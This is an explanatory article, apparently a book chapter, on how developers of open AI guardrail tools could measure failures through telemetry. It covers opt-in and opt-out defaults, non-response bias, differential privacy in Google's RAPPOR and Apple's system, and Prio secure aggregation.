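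Desktops may be overrepresented among the machines whose users volunteer to report to Debian. A commenter on the news site LWN, notriddle, compared the number of reporting machines that regularly used a core part of the graphical desktop (86,505) with the number that used a basic component found on nearly all of them (219,666). This suggests that about 39% were desktops, which notriddle thought far too high for a system that runs on so many servers. The commenter had no count of Debian servers, but the suspicion is reasonable because a person installing a desktop is more likely to answer a prompt than a script setting up a hundred servers.

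KDE, which makes the Plasma desktop for Linux, has collected opt-in telemetry since version 5.18. *Metrics in KDE* (Edmundson, 2024) gives no participation rate but describes decisions that the data changed. A developer claimed that nobody still relied on OpenGL 2, an old graphics standard, but the telemetry showed that a proposed change would affect nearly 5% of users, so the team abandoned it. Four years later, the team found that a narrower change would affect less than 1% of users and went ahead with it.

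The first decision was safer than the second, because even a skewed sample can prove that such users exist. A figure below 1% could be too low if these users rarely opt in. Outsiders can't check the figure because none of the data is public, according to KDE's *Sprints/Plasma/2025/Topics/Telemetry*.

Edmundson also says that opt-in made it hard to expand data collection. The team had planned to collect more over time, but each addition would have meant asking every participant again, which was so awkward that the team gave up. GitHub did not have this problem when it added fields to its default-on telemetry.

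### Fedora's attempt to ask without a default

Fedora, a version of Linux backed by Red Hat, never reached the stage of measuring participation. In 2023, Red Hat developers proposed a setup screen that would show the telemetry switch as already on, although the underlying setting would stay off until the user finished the page. According to Fedora, this was meant to ensure that the data was meaningful while preventing uploads without the user's knowledge. The developers argued that few people would opt in and that those few would not be representative. When somebody objected on the mailing list that Linux users care about privacy, Zatloukal (2023), a Red Hat engineer, replied that those users could opt out.

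Most of the people who commented disliked the plan. Brockmeier (2024), in *"Opt-in" metrics planned for Fedora Workstation 42*, reports a straw poll of 530 forum users in which 61% preferred an explicit opt-in, 15% preferred an opt-out, and only 14% opposed all metrics. The voters also chose to take part, and people who follow a project's forum probably care more about such questions than most of its users do.

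The proposers then switched to a yes/no question with neither answer preselected. One critic, Marc Deop i Argemí, thought the default should be "off" because most people would click "yes" without understanding the question. Michael Catanzaro, one of the proposers, said the wording would be critical because the project would fail if too few people accepted. People who upgraded from an older version would not see the question, and their telemetry would stay off.

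The plan looked set for approval in July 2024. It ended on 19 August 2025, a week before the deadline for finished code, according to the project's tracker entry, *Opt-In Metrics for Fedora Workstation*, opened by Moloney (2024). Fedora says the proposers dropped the plan but gives no reason.

### Experiments on defaults

Ubuntu's users differ from Home Assistant's in many ways besides the default, so comparing the two projects can't show how much of the difference in participation the default causes. Experiments can isolate its effect by randomly showing different forms to similar people.

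In *Defaults, Framing and Privacy* (2002), Johnson, Bellman and Lohse asked members of an online panel whether they wanted to hear about more health surveys. The first experiment had 277 participants and used a single checkbox. The second had 235 and used "yes" and "no" buttons, which allowed a version with no default. The table shows the percentage who agreed to further contact.

| Form | Doing nothing means no | No default | Doing nothing means yes |
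|---|---|---|---|
| Checkbox, "Notify me" | 48.2% | Not tested | 73.8% |
| Checkbox, "Do NOT notify me" | 69.2% | Not tested | 96.3% |
| Buttons, "Notify me" | 59.9% | 88.5% | 89.2% |
| Buttons, "Do NOT notify me" | 44.2% | 70.8% | 76.9% |

The usual opt-in form, an empty box next to "Notify me", had a participation rate of 48.2%, and the usual opt-out form, an empty box next to "Do NOT notify me", had a rate of 96.3%. Part of this difference comes from the wording rather than the default. When people had to choose between two buttons, the rate was 88.5%. This is the most useful figure for a developer because it is almost as high as the rate with "yes" selected in advance. But these people had just completed a survey voluntarily, and Johnson and colleagues warn that the result may not apply to privacy decisions or to less willing groups.

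*Defaults versus framing* (Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with buttons in a larger study of 1,920 people in the United States. It found that positive wording raised participation but found no evidence that the default did. It did find a default effect for a hypothetical decision about organ donation. Participants were recruited from a website that pays people for small tasks such as surveys, so many may have had a firm view about receiving more of them. The study did not repeat the checkbox experiment, which had produced the well-known gap between 48% and 96%.

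The evidence from real websites is stronger. *(Un)informed Consent* (2019) describes three experiments that tested cookie notices on 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site. In one, visitors saw notices with boxes for categories of cookies or for individual companies. When the boxes were already ticked, about 30% of mobile visitors and 10% of desktop visitors accepted everything. When the boxes were empty, fewer than 0.1% did, although 1% to 4% allowed at least one category or company.

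The researchers checked their results against 3 million records from Cookiebot, a company that supplies such notices to websites. With the boxes ticked in advance, 98.84% of Cookiebot's users accepted everything, compared with 5.59% when the boxes were empty. The 98.84% is far higher than the shopping site's 30% mainly because it covers only people who either accepted or declined everything, while the 30% also counts visitors who ignored the notice. Calculated the same way as Cookiebot's, the shopping site's figure for the category notice was 83.55%.

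Defaults are likely to matter for software tools too, but the ratio will probably be smaller than the several hundred to one seen among shoppers. Most visitors to the shopping site left within ten seconds, and many of the cookies were for advertising. An engineer installing a guardrail has more time, may trust the project, and may want the next version to work better.

Defaults can also change who takes part. In *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data*, Lin and Strulov-Shlain (2023) asked 5,028 Facebook users how much money they would want for parts of their Facebook data. The researchers bought data from some participants, so people had a reason to answer honestly. People asked for 14% to 22% less when "yes" was preselected than when "no" was, and the prices on a form with no default fell in between.

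The people who asked for less money tended to be younger, poorer and less educated, and the design of the form also influenced them more. A form designed to collect as much data as possible can therefore attract even more people from groups that are already over-represented. In Lin and Strulov-Shlain's simulations, switching from the form that collected the most data to the least biased one reduced bias by 46.5% on average and the amount of data by only 7.7%. The forms also differed in the prices they displayed, which had a larger effect than the default, so changing only the default can't be expected to produce the same result.

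### How much non-response distorts an estimate

Non-response bias depends on how many users are missing and how different they are. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng expressed this in a formula in 2018:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The error is the average among installations that report minus the average among all installations. Here f is the share that report, σ is the standard deviation of the trait the developer wants to measure, and ρ is the correlation between reporting and that trait. The correlation is zero if reporting is unrelated to the trait, and negative if installations with the trait report less often.

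The formula follows from the definition of correlation. Let R be 1 for an installation that reports and 0 for one that doesn't. The error equals the covariance of R and the trait, divided by f. The covariance is ρ times the standard deviations of R and the trait, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by f gives the formula.

Suppose an open guardrail has a million installations and a check fails on 5% of them. The standard deviation of a yes/no trait with a rate of 5% is √(0.05 × 0.95), or about 0.218. Suppose also that 2% of installations report and that the correlation is −0.01, perhaps because operators who are annoyed by failures are less inclined to help. Then

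error = −0.01 × √(0.98/0.02) × 0.218 = −0.01 × 7 × 0.218 ≈ −0.015,

and the developer's estimate is about 3.5% instead of 5%.

In this example, even a correlation as small as −0.01 means that about 1.4% of the failing installations report, compared with 2.0% of the others. The developer receives about 695 reports of failure rather than the 1,000 that a perfectly representative sample of 20,000 would contain.

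The large sample makes the mistake harder to notice. If the developer treats the 20,000 reports as a random sample, the usual calculation gives a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points at 99% confidence, which seems to rule out the true figure. Lin and Strulov-Shlain cite a real case in which large but unrepresentative samples overestimated COVID-19 vaccine uptake by 14 to 17 percentage points.

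Meng's formula also shows how many random reports would be equally accurate. A random sample of n reports has a typical error of σ/√n. Setting this equal to the size of the error above and solving for n gives

n = f / ((1 − f) × ρ²) = 0.02 / (0.98 × 0.0001) ≈ 204.

The 20,000 reports give an estimate about as accurate as 204 random ones would. A larger user base would not help, because 200,000 reports from ten million installations would give the same accuracy if the participation rate and the correlation stayed the same. The table repeats the calculation for higher participation rates.

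| Share reporting | Reports from a million installations | Estimate (true rate 5%) | Equivalent random reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20,000 | 3.5% | 204 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 4.3% | 1,111 |
| 25% | 250,000 | 4.6% | 3,333 |
| 60% | 600,000 | 4.8% | 15,000 |

The statistical argument for turning telemetry on by default is that, when 60% of users take part, the error is less than 0.2 percentage points and the data is almost as useful as the 16,000 random reports Cox wanted for Go.

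The table may overstate the benefit of reporting by default, though, because it assumes the same correlation at every participation rate. At 2% participation, a failing installation is about a third less likely to report than a working one. At 60%, the same correlation produces a much narrower gap, with 57.9% of failing installations reporting and 60.1% of the others. If failing installations remained a third less likely to report, the estimate would still be about 3.5%, despite the 580,000 extra reports. Reporting by default improves the estimate only if it brings in the under-represented users as well as more of the willing ones.

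The developer can't calculate the correlation from the reports, because it depends on the installations that don't send them. Even counting refusals can draw objections. Mozilla once used an add-on in a 1% sample of Firefox browsers to check whether people had disabled telemetry. *Mozilla is still screwing around with privacy in Firefox*, an angry blog post, objected that its author had already refused telemetry, and that people could refuse the add-on only by creating a setting described in a comment on Mozilla's bug tracker. Ubuntu's opt-out flag is open to a milder version of the same objection.

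### Privacy-minded users disappear from the data

In *Telemetry Is Not Your Enemy*, Glyph argues that refusing telemetry can harm the people who refuse. Developers decide what to change partly from what they know about users, and some of that knowledge comes from telemetry. If privacy-minded users opt out of everything while indifferent users click through every prompt, developers will know far more about the indifferent ones. Glyph concludes that software will offer fewer features that respect privacy over time.

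FreedomBox, Debian-based software for running a private home server, leaves Debian's popularity contest off because the project focuses on privacy. It later asked for volunteers to turn the contest on, so that the project could better estimate its number of users and show Debian which packages it depends on. Debian's figures for November 2026 include 1,064 FreedomBox machines, but there is no way to tell from them how many others exist.

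A low telemetry count once helped privacy-minded Firefox users. Ritter, a Firefox engineer, describes a setting, "Resist Fingerprinting", that makes a browser harder to recognise from one website to the next. Its users complained so often about broken pages that managers wanted to block it. In the telemetry, these users made up a tiny share of the total, so the setting stayed. The count was probably too low, since people who look for such a setting are also likely to disable telemetry. If the managers had been deciding whether to pay for improvements, the same low count would have worked against the setting's users.

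Glyph's conclusion is too strong, because developers can learn about users without telemetry. The Firefox users were vocal on the bug tracker, and a developer who cares about privacy can protect it without counting how many users asked for it. But the argument applies to small groups with unusual needs who don't contact developers.

Turning telemetry on by default may not make privacy-minded users more likely to report. Suppose 100 of a tool's 1,000 users are privacy-minded and only five of them report, whatever the default. If telemetry is opt-in and 10% of the other 900 users turn it on, privacy-minded users send five of the 95 reports, or about 5%. If it is opt-out and 90% of the others leave it on, privacy-minded users send five of 815, or 0.6%. The true share is 10%, so in this example opt-out collects more than eight times as many reports but gives a much worse estimate of how many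 users care about privacy.

For an open guardrail, the users missing from the data could include hospitals and law firms, whose patients and clients write about very private matters. A filter that handled medical language badly could then look reliable in the totals, because the organizations where it failed would rarely share their data.

### Whether silence counts as consent

If 90% of users leave telemetry on, the share who agreed to it may be lower, depending on why they didn't turn it off.

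Suppose a host asks dinner guests whether anyone minds the dog coming in, and nobody speaks. The host can reasonably treat this as agreement, because the guests heard the question, knew how the host would interpret their silence, and could easily have objected. But a guest hasn't agreed if they were out of the room, or if they stayed quiet because the last person to object had to leave.

Default-on telemetry often fails the first of these conditions because many users never see the notice. Ubuntu's screen did better because it gave people a chance to read the question. Cox's original plan for Go allowed a week for objections, but only people who knew the week had started could use it to object.

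Even a click can be weak evidence that a user willingly consented. In a small survey that accompanied the cookie experiments in *(Un)informed Consent*, 44 of the 61 people who had clicked on a notice said they did so because it annoyed them. Almost a quarter of participants wrongly thought they had to accept cookies to use the site.

Many people may also have no settled view. Willis writes in *Why Not Privacy by Default?* that most consumers oppose tracking but also want many of its benefits. People with mixed feelings may keep whatever default they are given, so a high participation rate could show only that few of them felt strongly enough to change it.

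Supporters of opt-out can reply that silence under opt-in is just as hard to interpret. In Johnson and colleagues' experiment, with positively worded buttons, 59.9% of people agreed when "no" was already selected and 88.5% agreed when they had to choose. Apparently, many of the people who stayed out when "no" was preselected would have said yes if they had been required to answer. A developer who treats their silence as refusal loses data they would have been willing to share.

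But if a developer wrongly reads silence as a no, only the project is worse off, because it loses a report. Wrongly reading silence as a yes harms the user, because the project takes data from somebody who would have refused. That harm is very small if the data is a weekly count of failed checks with no identifier, and greater if it is a record of every command tied to a device number.

Cox's test for Go was whether the vast majority of users would accept the default after a half-hour explanation. Passing this test is a good reason to think a default is reasonable, but it does not show that users consented, because most never hear the explanation and some would still refuse after hearing it. European and British law has stricter rules on what counts as consent.

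A question with no default avoids much of this difficulty, because the developer gets an actual answer. It may also lose few participants, judging by the 88.5% in the 2002 experiment, although Fedora dropped its plan before anyone could see whether that holds for software. Many guardrails and inference engines run on servers where no one is watching the screen, so a prompt would go unanswered. But NeMo Guardrails already needs a configuration file, and NVIDIA could require every new file to state whether telemetry is on or off. An engineer would then decide once, and the decision would apply wherever scripts reuse the file. The bank's customers would still have no say, which is a good reason to keep their messages out of the reports whatever the engineer decides.

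## RAPPOR and Apple: noise added on the device

A company may refuse telemetry because it doesn't want anyone to know that its safety checks are failing. It might agree if each report had a fair chance of being false, so that no single report could prove a failure. Google and Apple have collected data this way from people's browsers and phones. The device adds random noise to its answer before sending it, and Google or Apple corrects for the noise when adding up the answers.

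### The definition of differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one participant's data can change a result. Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova (2014), in *RAPPOR*, the paper that describes Google's system, write the limit as

P(A(v₁) ∈ R) ≤ e^ε × P(A(v₂) ∈ R).

Here A is the procedure that turns a true answer into a noisy report, v₁ and v₂ are any two possible true answers, and R is any set of possible reports. For a guardrail, v₁ might be "a check failed open this week" and v₂ "no check failed open". The inequality means no report is more than e^ε times as likely under one true answer as under the other.

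Epsilon (ε) sets how strict the limit is. At zero, the report reveals nothing. At 1, a report can be at most 2.7 times as likely under one answer as under the other. That maximum rises to about 55 times at 4 and about 1.2 million times at 14. Francis writes in *Differential privacy at the end of the rainbow* that theorists generally regard values below 0.1 as very safe and values below 1 as probably acceptable. But Erlingsson and colleagues found values from 0.01 to 10 in the literature. OpenDP, which keeps a registry of real deployments, says there are few guidelines for choosing a value.

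Either the device or a server can add the noise. In the local version, each device randomises its own answer, so the company never receives the true one. In the central version, a trusted server collects the true answers and adds noise to the total before anyone else sees it. In this version, the inequality compares two sets of answers that differ in one participant's data.

Differential privacy does not hide facts about a whole group. If the totals show that a certain version's jailbreak check fails at most hospitals, attackers will suspect every hospital that runs that version, including those that sent no report. The guarantee still holds, because the attackers would have learned the same thing without any one hospital's data. The guarantee covers only the answer itself, so a noisy report can still arrive with a network address that identifies the sender.

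### Randomised response

The simplest way to add noise on the device comes from survey research. In the 1960s, researchers wanted to ask about sensitive subjects, such as membership in the Communist Party, without learning any one person's true answer. In one version of the method, the respondent secretly flips a coin and tells the truth if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the respondent flips again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails.

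Respondents therefore give their true answer 75% of the time, and anyone who says "yes" can claim the coin toss produced that answer. A party member is three times as likely to say "yes" as anyone else, so epsilon is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

Software can use a weighted coin to get any epsilon the developer wants. It reports the true answer with probability

p = e^ε/(1 + e^ε)

and the opposite answer otherwise. With an epsilon of 1, p is about 0.731, so roughly 27% of reports are false.

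The developer can't tell which reports are false but knows how many to expect. Suppose N devices report and T of them have a true answer of "yes". On average, Tp of those will report "yes", as will (N − T)(1 − p) of the others. Setting the sum of these equal to the number of "yes" reports and solving for T gives the estimate

T ≈ (yes count − N(1 − p))/(2p − 1).

### Fifty failures among 10,000 guardrails

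Suppose 10,000 guardrail deployments each report once, with an epsilon of 1, whether a check failed open this week, and that checks really failed open at 50 of them. The developer can expect about 2,713 "yes" reports. If no checks had failed open, it would expect about 2,689, which is about 23 fewer.

Chance alone moves the count by more than that. Each report has a variance of p(1 − p), so the "yes" count has a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.731 × 0.269), or about 44. The developer divides by 2p − 1, or 0.462, to get the estimate, and this raises the standard deviation to about 96 deployments. The 50 failures are too few to distinguish from that noise. In about three weeks out of ten, the estimate would be negative.

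A trusted server could publish a much more accurate total. One deployment can change the true total by at most one, so the server only has to add enough noise to hide that difference. It can draw this noise from the Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and makes larger values exponentially rarer. With an epsilon of 1, the noise has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4, and the published total would be within three of the true one in 95% of weeks. But the server would hold every company's true answer, and a thief or a court order could expose them.

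The table shows what happens if the failure rate stays at 0.5% and more deployments take part.

| Deployments reporting | True failures | Standard deviation, noise on each device | Standard deviation, noise on a trusted server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 | 96 | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | 500 | 303 | 1.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 960 | 1.4 |

The number of failures grows in proportion to the number of deployments, while the total noise added on the devices grows only with the square root of the number of deployments. With a million deployments, the 5,000 failures are more than five standard deviations above zero, so the developer would almost certainly notice them. A fault that affected only 50 of the million would be even harder to detect than before.

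Few open safety tools have a million deployments, but their developers could raise epsilon instead. At an epsilon of 4, the standard deviation for 10,000 deployments falls to about 14, so the 50 failures become visible. However, this weakens privacy because each deployment would report its true answer 98% of the time. A "yes" would raise the chance that a deployment's check had failed open from 0.5% to about 22%, compared with to only 1.3% at an epsilon of 1. Adding noise also doesn't reduce non-response bias, because the correction formula estimates failures only among the deployments that report.

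### RAPPOR in Chrome

Google (2014) announced RAPPOR as a way to find bugs and protect users' security without learning about individuals. One of its first uses was to detect malicious software that changes people's browser settings, such as their homepage. Google wanted to know which homepages were common, but a person's homepage can reveal their employer or religion.

A homepage is not a yes/no answer, so Chrome first turned its address into a row of 128 bits. Two mathematical functions each picked a position from the address, and Chrome set the bits in those positions to one and left the rest at zero. Chrome then added noise twice:

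1. It replaced each bit with a coin flip 75% of the time, stored the result, and used it for all later reports about the same homepage.
2. For each report, it randomised the stored bits again. A stored one became a one in the report 75% of the time, and a stored zero became a one half the time.

The first step protects people who report every day. Without it, anyone who collected enough reports from one person could average out the noise. In the survey with two coins, if someone answered "yes" 75 times out of 100, the chance that the true answer was "no" would be about 1 in 10²⁴. Because Chrome stored its noisy bits, averaging could reveal only those bits. The second step stops the stored bits from acting as a persistent identifier, because reports from the same browser can differ.

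A single report about a homepage had an epsilon of 0.53. By the paper's formula, epsilon could not exceed about 2.04, no matter how many reports were sent about the same homepage.

Google could not read addresses directly from the totals, so it had to start with a list of 8,616 candidate addresses and work out which ones would explain the pattern of bits. About 14 million browsers reported each day, and Google found 31 unexpected homepages, some of them probably chosen by users. A homepage was detectable only if about 0.1% of the reporting browsers, or 14,000, used it, so malware that had hijacked 5,000 browsers would have gone unnoticed.

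Erlingsson and colleagues also tested RAPPOR on the names of programs running on 10,133 Windows computers. They estimated that one malicious program, BADAPPLE.COM, appeared in 2.6% of reports. The analysis found only nine other programs, all standard parts of Windows or similarly common. RAPPOR can therefore measure some kinds of misuse if the misuse is widespread and the developer already knows what to look for.

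According to the paper, the users whose browsers sent reports had opted in to sharing statistics. Access Now's *Differential privacy, part 3* reports that by 2017 Chrome was sending the data unless users opted out during installation. Access Now, a digital-rights group, searched Chrome's public code and found 135 measurements that used RAPPOR. The total epsilon for repeated reports of the same value was 4.39 for 107 of them and 7.78 for the other 28.

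Each measurement had its own privacy limit, even when several revealed the same fact. For example, Chrome on Android reported a site's address once when the site displayed a banner for an app and again when the user dismissed it. Both reports showed that the user had visited the site, so the user had less protection than either limit implied. Access Now still considered the system good for privacy in practice, because few of the measurements were sensitive and Chrome would otherwise probably have sent them without noise.

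### Apple's system

Apple announced its system in 2016 and explained it in more detail the following year. It covers people who agree to share analytics, and Apple's *Learning with Privacy at Scale* reports that it runs on hundreds of millions of users' devices. Apple used it to learn which emoji and new words people type, which types of health data they record, and which websites drain the battery in its Safari browser.

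To report an emoji, an iPhone picks one of 65,536 functions at random and uses it to turn the emoji into a position in a row of 1,024 bits. It sets the bit at that position to one. At an epsilon of 4, it then flips each bit with a probability of about 12%, which leaves around 120 bits wrong. Apple's server adds up the rows from many phones and estimates how often people use each of 2,600 emoji. To report websites that drain the battery, the phone uses a variant that sends a single bit and flips it with probability 1/(e^ε + 1), as in randomised response. This probability is 1.8% at an epsilon of 4.

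The phone sends a limited number of reports per day without a device identifier. Apple's server discards the network address, shuffles the reports and separates them by subject, so that staff can't tell whether a report about an emoji and one about a website came from the same person. The totals go to teams within Apple. Users can view the reports in their phone's settings, but the answer in each one appears only as a string of scrambled digits.

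Apple used the system to find at least one fault. The new words people typed included "lov", "th" and "kno", which are common words missing their last letter. Apple worked out that people were accidentally pressing the leftmost suggestion above the keyboard, which inserts whatever they have typed so far. People who do this will probably blame themselves and not report it.

### The dispute over Apple's epsilon

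Apple did not reveal its epsilon when it launched the system. To find it, Tang, Korolova and colleagues decompiled the code, watched it run in a debugger, and changed its settings (*Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, 2017).

They found that each item had an epsilon of 1 or 2, which is within the usual academic range. But a device could send several items a day, and the worst-case privacy loss for one person is the sum of the epsilons of all their noisy reports. The table shows the daily limits in macOS 10.12.3 for the four uses Apple had first announced.

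| Type of data | Epsilon per item | Items per day | Daily total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Links that open a page inside an app | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Search hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All four | | 14 | 16 |

Macs did not yet collect the links, so their actual limit was 6 a day. The limit was 14 a day on iPhones with iOS 10, which allowed one new word a day. The allowance renewed every day and any unused part carried over, so an iPhone could reach a total of 420 in a month. Nothing capped the total over the device's lifetime.

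Tang and colleagues praised some of Apple's precautions, such as software that blocked the sending of items with an epsilon above 2 even if someone had tampered with the configuration. But they objected that Apple could raise the limits without telling anyone, and they found that the daily total had risen by at least 29 in a test version of iOS 11. The reports also showed which features a person used and in which language, because Apple added noise only to the content.

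Apple disputed the figures, Wired reported, arguing that the researchers had added up the epsilons of unrelated data as if someone could combine them, and that it was unclear how anyone could usefully connect emoji with health data. It also pointed out that the collection was opt-in and that it did not build profiles of individuals. Aleksandra Korolova, one of the researchers, replied that differential privacy is supposed to protect people even if the company behaves badly. Apple could abandon its other safeguards without users knowing, and an outsider might connect the data in a way Apple had not thought of.

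Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, gave Wired an example of what an epsilon of 14 could mean. In his example, a phone reports that its owner has a condition that affects one person in a million. Someone with the condition can be 1.2 million times as likely to send this report as someone without it. That ratio roughly offsets the condition's rarity, so after one report an analyst could be about 50% sure that the owner has the condition. After a second report, the analyst would be almost certain.

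The example makes Apple's system look worse than it was, because it applies the whole daily total to one fact. Most of that total of 14 came from links into apps. For health data, Tang and colleagues found that the Mac allowed two items a week, each with an epsilon of 1, so reaching 14 would have taken seven weeks. An analyst would also have needed to know which reports came from the same phone.

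However, Apple's critics were right about repeated reports on the same habit. Access Now noted that Apple kept data for up to three months and that Apple's later technical paper did not refute the finding of unlimited privacy loss over time. Brogan reports in *Privacy gaps in Apple’s data collection scheme revealed* that researchers at Imperial College London have since shown that someone's preferred emoji skin tone and political leaning could be inferred from data protected with Apple's method.

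Apple now publishes some of its settings. Its *Differential Privacy Overview* gives an epsilon of 4 for each report on websites that drain the battery, with up to two reports a day, so the worst-case privacy loss from this use alone is 8 a day. *Differential Privacy Configurations Comparative Analysis* (2025) found that epsilon varied more widely in industry than in academic research and that companies disclosed too little about their choices.

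### The cost of repeated reports

The guardrail example has the same problem if deployments report every week. If each report has an epsilon of 1, the total epsilon after a year is 52. A deployment whose check failed open every week would send about 38 "yes" reports, compared with about 14 from one whose check never failed. Anyone who could link a deployment's reports could easily tell the two apart.

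The developer could spread an epsilon of 1 over the whole year, or about 0.02 per week. Each report would then be true only 50.5% of the time, and the weekly estimate for 10,000 deployments would have a standard deviation of about 5,200. Even a trusted server would have to add noise with a standard deviation of about 74, enough to hide the 50 failures. False reports would also have more influence, because the correction formula magnifies every report. A deployment that always sent "yes" would count as more than 50 failures.

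Storing a noisy answer, as Chrome did, works well for facts that rarely change, such as the type of processor, but badly for failures that come and go, because each change calls for a new noisy answer. In an extreme example from Erlingsson and colleagues, asking people their age in days every day would eventually reveal it, unless the developer stopped after a certain number of reports or kept adding far more noise.

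Asking less often is more practical. If each deployment reported once per release whether a check had ever failed open, and the developer made four releases a year, the yearly total would be 4 rather than 52. The developer would learn about faults later but could still compare one release with the next.

Apple made reports hard to link by dropping identifiers and IP addresses. Go does much the same without adding noise. This helps a great deal if the developer drops the information as promised, but the mathematics doesn't enforce that promise. NVIDIA would have to leave its session number out of such reports.

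### What Google and Apple use now

Chrome no longer uses RAPPOR. Its developers were already replacing parts of it in 2018. *Remove RAPPOR stat collecting code* (Kochi, 2018) deleted measurements of two old web features because Chrome had switched to another system, UKM.

Google has since moved towards adding noise on servers, which makes the results far more accurate. To reduce how much users have to trust it, Google processes the data inside protected hardware meant to keep out even its own staff. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how Google uses this approach to learn what people record with the Recorder app on Pixel phones. Users who have switched on the "Improve for everyone" setting share encrypted transcripts, which a language model inside the hardware sorts by topic. Google receives only noisy totals, with an epsilon of 1 per user.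 The code is public, and a phone can check that the server is running it before the server can decrypt anything.

Another Google project, Android's SafetyCore, is very close to the guardrail example. It runs classifiers on the phone to detect unwanted content, and its developers hope to measure, without seeing the content, how many real threats the classifiers catch. Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, explain that Google is adding a layer of encryption that lets the server decrypt only the combined total, because researchers regularly find ways to extract secrets from protected hardware. Gascón and Raykova do not explain how a phone would check that an alert was correct, which is the hardest part of the problem for guardrails too.

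Apple still adds noise on the device and has extended the method to AI features. In April 2025, Apple described how it learns which prompts people type into Genmoji, a tool that draws custom emoji. It checks whether a fragment of text, such as "cowboy hat", has been used on randomly chosen devices, and each device sends either the true answer or a random one. Apple sets the noise so that it can detect a term only if hundreds of people use it. It planned to use the same method for its image and writing tools.

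Whole emails are too long and varied for this method. Apple instead generates artificial emails on many subjects and sends numerical summaries of them to a small number of devices. Each device compares these summaries with a few of its owner's recent emails and sends back a noisy signal about which artificial email is closest. Apple learns which subjects are common and can test its email summarization feature on realistic examples, while the real emails stay on the device.

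Apple's description of these methods gives no epsilon. With randomised response at an epsilon of 1, 300 users of a term would stand out among 10,000 polled devices but not among a million. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Apple polls small groups, uses weaker noise or has some further protection. As of September 2026, Apple states that it collects such trends, including trends in the content its AI features process, only from people who share device analytics. Separately, Apple may record the approximate size of a request to its servers, the feature used and how long the request took. Apple could use these records, which resemble ordinary telemetry, to detect that a feature had become slow but not that its answers had become worse.

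### Why a common failure is visible and a single abuser is not

If an update made a check fail open at 30% of the 10,000 deployments, the developer's estimate would be about 3,000, with a standard deviation of 96. The developer would easily detect the failure, even though more than a quarter of the reports were false. Comparing versions would show which update caused the failure, but not which companies were affected.

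The same noise makes it almost impossible to find one abuser. In the earlier illustration, 50 of the 100,000 servers running open models belonged to careless abusers. Suppose each server reported, with an epsilon of 1, whether its model was on a list of models with their safeguards removed, and only the abusers' models were on it. About 26,900 servers would answer "yes", but only about 37 of them would belong to abusers. The abusers' other 13 or so servers would answer "no". A "yes" would raise the chance that a server belonged to an abuser from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 740.

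Better analysis of the reports can't get around this, because the inequality limits what any single report can reveal. To reliably identify one abuser, a system would have to produce very different results depending on that person's data, which differential privacy rules out. The limit protects innocent servers and abusers equally, since the software can't distinguish them in advance.

A trusted server could publish an accurate count of the abusers, with a standard deviation of only 1.4. The developer could then see whether the problem was growing, for instance after a new guide to removing safeguards appeared online. The published count would not show who the abusers were, and Lagzdin and Ramage note that this remains true even if an analyst designs a question to single out one user. The server would still hold the true answers, unless the developer split each report between two servers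 so that neither could read it alone.

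## Prio and Firefox: reports split between two servers

A developer can get an accurate total without holding anyone's true answer if each device splits its report between two servers that belong to different organisations. Each server adds up the pieces it receives, and the two sums together give the total. This method is called secure aggregation, and it prevents any single server from seeing an individual report. *Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) describes a version fast enough for everyday telemetry, and Firefox now uses a descendant of it.

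### The arithmetic for three devices

Suppose three guardrail deployments each report a 1 if a check failed open this week and a 0 if none did. To keep the numbers small, this example uses only the last two digits of every sum, so 101 becomes 1 and 100 becomes 0.

The first deployment has to report a 1. It picks a random number from 0 to 99, say 37, and adds 64 to get 101, which equals 1 modulo 100. It sends 37 to server A and 64 to server B, and the other two deployments do the same with their own values.

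| | True value | Sent to server A | Sent to server B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment 1 | 1 | 37 | 64 |
| Deployment 2 | 0 | 82 | 18 |
| Deployment 3 | 1 | 55 | 46 |
| Sum, last two digits | 2 | 74 | 28 |

The servers then publish 74 and 28. These add up to 102, which becomes 2, the correct number of failures.

Neither server can work out what the first deployment reported. Server A has only a random number. Server B has 64, which the deployment would have sent if its value was 1 and its random number 37, or if its value was 0 and its random number 36. The two random numbers are equally likely, so no amount of computing power would help server B work out which value was reported.

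The example only works for fewer than 100 failures, because at 100 the total wraps round to 0. Prio avoids this by using much larger numbers, about 27 digits long in most of the paper's tests. It keeps the remainder after dividing by a large prime, instead of the last two digits.

The same method can count how many deployments fall into each of several ranges. For example, a guardrail could report which of four ranges its percentage of timed-out checks falls into. The report would be a list of four numbers, with a 1 for the range that applies and a 0 for each of the others, and the guardrail would split each number separately.

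### How Prio checks a report without reading it

In the simple scheme, one dishonest device can ruin the total. If the first deployment sent 37 and 13 instead of 37 and 64, it would add 50 failures rather than one, and neither server could detect this because 13 looks as random as 64. This is a serious risk for an open tool because anyone can read the reporting code, see where the reports go and write a program that sends false ones.

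Prio therefore makes each device prove that its value is allowed. A number x is 0 or 1 exactly when x × (x − 1) = 0. The servers can add their pieces without talking to each other, but they cannot multiply two split numbers that way. So the device does the multiplication and sends a proof that it did so correctly:

1. The device makes two straight lines, f and g. At position 1, f has the value x and g has the value x − 1. At position 0, both have random values.
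2. It multiplies the lines to get a curve, h. At position 1, h equals x × (x − 1), which is 0 if the report is valid. The device splits the description of h, and the random values, between the servers.
3. Each server works out its own pieces of f and g. Together the servers pick a random position r and check that f(r) × g(r) = h(r). They also check that h is 0 at position 1.

The servers run this check on their separate pieces, using extra random numbers from the device, and learn only whether the report passes.

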